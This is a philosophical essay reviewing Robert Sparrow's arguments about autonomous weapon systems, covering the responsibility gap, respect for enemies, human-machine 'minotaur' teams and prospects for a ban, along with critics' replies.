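Readers who think that minds matter more than bodies may find the conclusion about the doctor surprising but not absurd. Sparrow's account also depends heavily on how people currently react to machines. He says that anyone who sincerely believed a machine had feelings that deserve moral concern would be misusing language. But if most people came to believe this, it is hard to see why they would be the ones misusing it. He defended and refined the test in *Can machines be people?* (2011). The argument about weapons, however, requires only that the aircraft not be a person, which most of his critics accept.

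### Child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander without being responsible for what it does, as child soldiers already are. Children make decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But the children do not understand the moral significance of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks there is a fuzzy zone between mere tools, whose users are responsible for what happens, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. He expects AWS to enter this zone and stay in it for the foreseeable future.

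Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that the zone exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But they think child soldiers are different. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, had children abducted and armed, and he is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is to let a learner driver take the car out alone. By the same reasoning, whoever sent the aircraft is responsible for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers.

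They are surely right about Kony. But Sparrow can answer that their point covers only machines nobody should have trusted. If the aircraft had passed every test and respected hundreds of earlier surrenders, sending it would not have been negligent, and we would still not know whom to blame.

Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks it is incoherent to say that an autonomous weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. In his view, if an autonomous aircraft that carries out an unlawful bombing is a genuine agent, it is responsible for the bombing and has rights or interests of its own. Otherwise it is a human institution in physical form, and we should treat the bombing like any other problem of collective action, presumably by looking at everyone who had a part in building, approving and launching the aircraft.

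Sparrow can reasonably reply that a six-year-old who hits her brother has made a decision, even though we don't hold her fully responsible. But children clearly have minds, and it is less clear whether the aircraft has one. Sparrow says in a footnote that the aircraft's "reasons" are how an observer would interpret its behaviour, and that there might only be a calculation inside the machine. If so, it is not obvious why those "reasons" should excuse the officer.

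### Will humans keep approving attacks?

One way to avoid the problem is to require a human to approve every attack. The manager of the Army's robot programme assured Sparrow that a human would. Sparrow thinks this would work for a while but doubts it would last. Battles are getting faster, and in air combat there may soon be too little time for a human to decide. A weapon that needs approval also needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam or destroy. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI to identify the enemy.

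Some defensive weapons already fire without human approval. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and 24 navies were reportedly using it by 2009. Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) gives speed as the main reason for leaving humans out of such systems. A German system that protects tanks reacts in less than 400 milliseconds. But commanders only let Phalanx fire automatically when they are nearly certain that any fast-moving object is hostile, which is much easier to judge than whether someone is surrendering.

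Armies also seem to be changing what they mean by human control. In the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler reports that the United States and several of its allies increasingly argue that humans need not be able to interrupt every decision, as long as the weapon keeps to the commander's intentions. This is roughly what Sparrow predicted. Still, countries do sometimes give up useful weapons, and Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as an example.

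### Where the term "responsibility gap" comes from

Philosophers now call Sparrow's problem a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Sparrow did not use the term in 2007. It comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, an improved version of the robot dog AIBO learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child.

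Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that the makers of a learning machine gradually lose control of it. A machine that learns by trial and error while it is in use has to make some errors, even if nobody programmed it badly.

Sparrow's argument requires the machine to be something like an agent, since he accepts that officers are responsible for unpredictable shells. Matthias's argument has no such requirement, so it applies to many machines that already exist, while Sparrow thinks the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, and wants morality and the law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons.

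### Is a war crime like a bridge collapse?

Simpson and Müller think we already tolerate some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, somebody is at fault, perhaps an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is at fault if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, because building bridges that strong would be wasteful. They call the reliability we ought to require the "tolerance level", and want regulators to set one for AWS. If the aircraft failed to meet it, we could blame designers who cut corners, officers who used it in the wrong conditions or a government that never set proper standards. If everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for the bombing, and using the aircraft might still have been permissible. They suggest that an army might even be allowed to use robots that attack one non-combatant for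 every hundred combatants.

Simpson and Müller require that non-combatants on the other side be at less risk from the robots than they would be from human soldiers, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy would reduce this to 11 deaths, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. This is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and reduce it to 1 in a million for the rest, so we expect 10 deaths. The remaining risk is unequal, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think that good enough robots would be like the second policy, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less than before.

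This is a strong reply if the robots are safer, which Simpson and Müller admit is a difficult question. They think the robots are most likely to be safer in places where civilians rarely go, such as under water.

But the bombing is not much like a flood, because the aircraft picked out these particular soldiers and killed them for a reason. If their relatives asked who was responsible, they would be told that the aircraft met a standard set by the government that sent it. Simpson and Müller could reply that the relatives of people killed by stray shells do not get a much better answer, although in that case an officer at least chose the target. The gap they tolerate is also meant for simpler machines, whose goals the programmers have fixed, so it does not quite fit the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

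Müller, writing alone, accepts that autonomous weapons may leave some killings for which nobody is responsible, but denies that this is a reason to ban them. He thinks many such killings already happen in war, and that autonomous weapons could make them rarer. The aircraft could keep a full record of its orders and actions, which is more than investigators usually have. He would only rule out weapons that frequently leave nobody responsible.

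Sparrow and Müller both make allowances for accidents, but they disagree about more than how common the gaps would be, because Sparrow's argument also applies to lawful attacks. If the officer is not responsible when the aircraft chooses to bomb surrendering soldiers, then presumably the officer is not responsible when it chooses a lawful target either. The gap would then arise nearly every time an autonomous weapon killed someone, and keeping better records would not help. This answers Müller, but it also makes Sparrow's argument harder to believe. If an officer sends the aircraft to destroy enemy tanks and it does, the officer seems obviously responsible.

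### Is the commander responsible anyway?

Filler argues that AI creates no responsibility gap unless institutions allow one. A US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently hits another ship still loses her command, because she is responsible for the ship even when somebody else is steering. In the same way, an officer who authorises an AWS to attack certain kinds of target remains responsible for its attacks. The officer chose to launch a machine that might bomb the surrendering soldiers, even without choosing that particular attack. If the officer could not tell how the machine would respond to a surrender, it was wrong to launch it.

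This is probably the best reply for any weapon that armies are likely to build soon, but Sparrow has two answers. The captain loses her job, whereas a war criminal may go to prison for decades, and we normally want much stronger evidence of personal guilt before we imprison someone for that long. International law also makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An officer with a well-tested aircraft might have had no reason to expect a massacre. Sparrow accepts that we could decide to hold the officer responsible anyway, but he objects that we would be treating the officer unfairly to get justice for the dead.

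Filler partly agrees with Sparrow. Filler thinks nobody may use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. That would rule out the aircraft in Sparrow's example, or at least any use of it where enemy soldiers might surrender. The two disagree mainly about weapons that are predictable enough to use but still occasionally do something terrible.

Mukerji (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, rejects Sparrow's argument but accepts his conclusion. Mukerji holds that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. On this view, the army was wrong to let the aircraft decide, whether or not we can find an officer to blame for the bombing. Presumably it would have been wrong even if the aircraft had spared the soldiers.

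## Would killing by robot be wrong even if someone could answer for it?

By 2016 Sparrow suspected that his argument about responsibility covered only weapons with something like a mind of their own. Some of the autonomous weapons then in development seemed to have no agency, and if so, we can hold whoever launches them responsible. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) looks for an objection that would apply even then. He now calls a weapon that chooses its own targets autonomous only if it is so complex that nobody can be sure what it will attack, or why, even when it works perfectly, which excludes simpler systems such as Phalanx.

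In an interview six years earlier, in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) had counted at least 23 ethical issues with military robots. He has argued, for example, that governments may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own pilots. But the same worry applies to remote-controlled drones, so it does not show that there is anything especially wrong with autonomy.

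### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who helps develop autonomous weapons, thinks they could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not get frightened or angry, and an army could let it hold its fire until it had clearly identified its target, even if that meant losing the robot. It might also have better sensors and combine information from more sources.

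Sparrow thinks Arkin underestimates how hard it is to tell who is a legitimate target. A robot has to distinguish a man with a rifle from a man with a folded umbrella, often while moving and in bad light. It also has to allow for men who carry rifles as a matter of honour, as they do in some countries, and for old tanks in playgrounds that are there for children to climb on. Even an attack on a legitimate target may kill too many civilians, and how many is too many depends on what the attack would achieve and whether there will be another chance. In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level intelligence.

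Arkin responds by proposing an "ethical governor", software that would stop the robot from breaking the rules. Sparrow objects that ethics is not a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Arkin also suggests that a human could watch the robot's reasoning and step in, and others would have the robot ask for help when it is unsure. Either would give up much of the military advantage of autonomy. Sparrow adds that if we cannot trust a machine to judge an attack, we cannot trust it to notice that the attack is hard to judge. That seems too strong, because a junior doctor often knows that a case is beyond her without knowing what to do about it.

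Still, Sparrow concedes that AWS are not inherently indiscriminate, although some of their critics had said they were. There are few civilians under the sea, and existing systems can tell tanks and military aircraft from civilian vehicles and aircraft fairly reliably. If an army confined its AWS to targets like these in a clearly marked area, the weapons might make fewer mistakes than people would. Sparrow's doubts are mainly about using them in cities and in wars against insurgents.

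Sparrow may have conceded too little. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also called *Robots and Respect*, point to AlphaGo and Watson, which beat the best humans at the board game Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whether or not they understood what they were doing. AI has improved greatly since then, so it would be unwise to rely much on what computers could not do in 2016. But mistakes in war are harder to detect than losses at Go, because an army may never learn whether the man its robot shot was a combatant.

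### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

Arkin also argues that robots only have to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. He cites the conduct of American troops in Iraq as evidence that this standard is not very high.

Sparrow thinks it is wrong to judge robots by how human soldiers usually behave. Soldiers who carelessly kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by saying that other units usually kill three. We can demand that soldiers never kill civilians carelessly, because they are free not to, even though few armies meet that demand. If we send a robot expecting that it will attack some civilians, Sparrow thinks we can defend our decision only by claiming that nothing matters except the number of deaths.

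This argument overlooks that an officer who sends soldiers also expects, from long experience, that some of them will shoot the wrong people. If a robot would do so less often, it is hard to call the officer careless for choosing it. Every civilian in the area may also be safer, and Simpson and Müller treat this as a question of what we owe each of those people, not only of the total harm.

Sparrow also considers a version of Arkin's argument that appeals to consent. Brian Williams, who has written about the drone war in Pakistan, argued that civilians in the tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Civilians might prefer AWS for the same reason. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the alternative is to have frightened young men with guns threaten them. He is right that their preference does not justify the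 war, but if the war will happen anyway, it is hard to see why we should ignore their view of the least bad way to fight it.

### Recognising surrender

The aircraft in Sparrow's 2007 example bombed soldiers even though it could tell they wanted to surrender. A more realistic worry is that a robot would not notice that soldiers were surrendering. The laws of war also protect people too badly hurt to fight, and confining a robot to a marked area does not make either group much easier to recognise. Engineers could program it to look for white flags, or armies could agree that anyone who gives up will switch on a "surrender beacon". Neither would help a badly wounded man lying alone in a ditch, who looks much like a man waiting in ambush. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew to stay afloat and be unable to fight, but it can look like any other warship on radar.

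Sparrow (2015) had already asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* whether this rules out all AWS. He thinks it does not rule out weapons whose targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. That seems right, since an artillery shell can't recognise a surrender either. Weapons that hunt for targets over long periods are harder to defend, and he expects them to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

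Engineers may eventually solve this problem. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) discusses the objection and describes modern AWS as another step towards less brutal wars. Sparrow accepts that if robots could recognise surrender, worries about whom they attack would probably not rule out using them at sea or in the air. An objection to AWS that does not depend on the state of the technology therefore needs a different basis.

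### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow draws on *War and Massacre*, a 1972 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel wanted to explain why we may not do certain things to people in war, even to win it sooner. He argued, in the spirit of Kant, that whatever we do to someone on purpose must express an attitude to that person, not merely to the situation, and that the person should be able to recognise this. Firing at a soldier because he threatens you can meet this test, but bombing his family to break his morale does not.

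On this view, distinction does more than keep the number of deaths down. A soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant accepts that the person may have a right to be left alone, and she treats them as a human being even if she then shoots them. A robot might sort people into combatants and civilians just as accurately, but it has no attitude towards any of them. If the robot decides, in some sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and Sparrow thinks this looks profoundly disrespectful.

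He then objects that his own argument treats the robot as the killer. In a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he described AWS this way, as weapons that in some sense determine who lives and who dies. But if the robot has no agency, it is only a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. She can have an attitude to her enemies. She doesn't know exactly whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or a soldier who lays a mine. If they can respect their enemies, presumably she can too.

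Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing, so the comparison might count against those weapons rather than in favour of AWS. He also thinks that the more supporters of AWS praise a weapon for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe their claim that it merely carries out the officer's intentions.

### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow argues that even if the robot is only a tool, killing with it may be disrespectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead feel nothing, because it expresses contempt for their humanity. Mutilation is partly defined by custom, and Sparrow thinks the same is true of respectful ways to kill. He thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows a profound disrespect for human life. An officer who sends one therefore disrespects her enemies, whatever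 she privately feels about them.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that if they call the robot a tool when they discuss who did the killing, they must also include it when they discuss what tool was used, because the officer launches a robot that may launch a missile rather than launching the missile herself.

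Sparrow concludes that governments should ban AWS as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He admits it is odd to put a weapon in this category by passing a law, since something evil in itself should not need a law to make it so. But chemical weapons also became taboo only after a long argument, and we now think the ban recognised that they were already evil. He also admits the case is much weaker than critics of AWS might like.

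Surveys make this objection weaker still. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter polled Americans in 2013, 55% opposed AWS, including 39% who opposed them strongly. In a survey that Human Rights Watch published in 2021, 61% of respondents were opposed, and about two-thirds of those opponents, or roughly 40% of everyone asked, agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill. That is a lot of people, but horror at mutilating corpses is nearly universal. Sparrow accepts that the revulsion may fade as armies start using AWS, and the objection would presumably then fade too.

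Customs about respect are also fairly easy to override. In many places it is disrespectful to wear shoes in a temple, but nobody expects firefighters to take off their boots. If AWS really did save civilians, it is hard to believe that a custom should stop an army from using them. Sparrow would say that the custom about corpses is backed by a deeper duty to respect our enemies. But armies gain little from mutilating corpses, so they give up almost nothing by obeying that duty.

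### Three replies from philosophers

Jenkins and Purves argue that there is no real difference between AWS and the weapons we already accept. If firing artillery at people you can't see is compatible with respect, so is launching a robot. They add that if an army could send either soldiers or AWS, and AWS would kill fewer civilians, sending AWS would fit our ordinary idea of respect.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow insists that we owe respect to the people we attack as well as to those we spare. He suggests that using an evil weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives", but he doesn't claim that we should never use one. He thinks only the most hardline philosophers would rule it out however many lives were at stake. His view is more plausible than theirs, but it leaves open the possibility that an officer should sometimes send the robot and regret it.

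In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that an officer should sometimes use AWS. Kahn imagines a university that owns a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most of us would be happy for a robot to exterminate them, but we balk at doing the same to people, perhaps because it treats them like rats. Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that sending AWS expresses this contempt. Kahn then considers an officer in a just war who has to capture a position, and whose AWS would be less likely than her soldiers to attack civilians. An attack may well stop a civilian from living their life, which contempt alone does not do. Kahn concludes that protecting the civilians matters more, and that respect for human dignity can even *require* the officer to use the AWS.

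Kahn is probably right about this officer, though the ranking of the two kinds of wrong is assumed more than argued for. But that does not settle whether governments should ban AWS. Many governments have banned anti-personnel mines, even though there may be a few places where an army could use them without endangering civilians. A ban on AWS could likewise make sense even if it sometimes ruled out the best weapon for the job. That would depend on how armies would actually use AWS, not on whether the weapons are evil in themselves.

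Jenkins and Purves later moved some way towards Sparrow. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins propose that people who volunteer for an army in effect sign a contract with the soldiers on the other side. Each gives up the right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack. But they give up this right only to someone who can have duties, which requires understanding what it means to lose a life. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a robot could ever understand this, because it has no plans of its own and no sense that it will die. An officer therefore can't pass her permission to attack on to a robot. An enemy soldier could resent her for sending one to kill him, just as he could if she sent a pack of trained dogs.

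This explains better than custom does why killing by robot might be wrong, because it doesn't depend on opinion polls and would apply even to a robot that never attacked a civilian. But Skerker and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to simple AWS, since an officer who uses one does the killing herself. They think it applies to more sophisticated machines that kill on their own but still can't have duties. Sparrow placed AWS in roughly this fuzzy zone in 2007, so anyone who doubted that a weapon could be in it will doubt this argument too. One of the three also admits to not finding death by robot any worse than death by terrorist.

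### When the machine gives the orders

These arguments are all about machines that kill people. But Sparrow had already noted in 2007 that a pilot may decide to fire only because an AI has identified the enemy for her. The Strategy Bridge's 2019 essay *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* applies the argument about respect to such systems. It holds that people who make the decision to kill, or choose to act on the machine's advice, still respect those they attack.

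That depends on whether they really decide. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, doubt that they will for long. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had predicted that armies would rely on "centaurs", teams in which humans direct machines, as the human half of a centaur directs the horse. Sparrow and Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, expect more "minotaurs", teams in which the machine does the thinking and the humans do the physical work, as a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body.

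Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. A computer can combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to find targets, but people still have to haul guns through mud, clear buildings and repair engines. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. Software decides where to store the goods, and the workers could not find them without its instructions. In war, a gun crew might load and move an artillery piece while a computer chose what to fire at. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukraine had taken significant steps in this direction.

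This can happen even if the machine has no formal authority. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and has asked companies for ideas about adding an AI "battlefield assistant". People tend to trust automated advice too much, especially if it is usually right. If the AI can see more of the battle than the soldier can, ignoring it may also put the rest of the squad in danger. Sparrow and Henschke argue that its advice will, over time, come to work like an order. They suspect that Phalanx is already a minotaur in practice, even when a human has to approve each shot.

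This is the most convincing part of Sparrow's work on weapons, partly because it assumes so little about what the technology can do. It also fits later developments. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) reports that armies increasingly use AI to support decisions, and describes the result as agency shared by humans and machines. If that is right, the question of whether a human or a machine decided to attack will often have no clear answer.

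Sparrow and Henschke are surprisingly open to minotaurs. An AI commander might prevent soldiers from shooting their own side, save lives and win battles, and an army with a just cause has good reason to want to win. They consider the Kantian objection that a machine can't respect the soldiers it sends to die, and the objection that it would have arbitrary power over them, which Sparrow also makes against friendly superintelligence. But soldiers already agree to let generals use them for larger purposes, and generals already have something like arbitrary power over them. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that there is something wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths, because it suggests that the machines matter more, but they don't develop this feeling into an argument.

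Sparrow and Henschke are also more relaxed about responsibility than Sparrow was in 2007. If a machine sends soldiers to their deaths, the soldiers' parents may want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke expect somebody higher up the chain of command to be held responsible, legally if not morally. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow thought it might be unfair to blame an officer for a machine's choices, and the later paper doesn't explain why it would now be fair.

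Sparrow has also written an essay called *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle is *From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*.

### Would a ban work?

Sparrow has also campaigned for limits on these weapons. He was a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts that included Noel Sharkey, and he published a paper on arms control for robotic weapons in 2009. Human Rights Watch published a critical report on AWS in 2012, and the following year a coalition of campaign groups began to call for a treaty against them.

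Governments have discussed AWS at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. These talks require consensus, so a country that wants to keep its AWS can block a ban. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York. Russia was one of the three votes against.

Sparrow argued in 2016 that competition between armies makes a treaty necessary. That competition also makes it hard to get countries to agree to one, and in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* he acknowledges a real danger that countries would build AWS even with a treaty in place. He thinks philosophers may have little to say about whether a ban is realistic.

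Minotaurs also make a treaty harder to draft. A treaty that required a human to pull the trigger would still allow a soldier to fire at every prompt from his headset. Sparrow and Henschke want governments to consider whether to ban minotaurs as well, at least in some roles, but they are not sure that this is feasible. Compliance would certainly be difficult to check, because an inspector can see whether a weapon has a trigger but not how often the soldier holding it disagrees with the computer.
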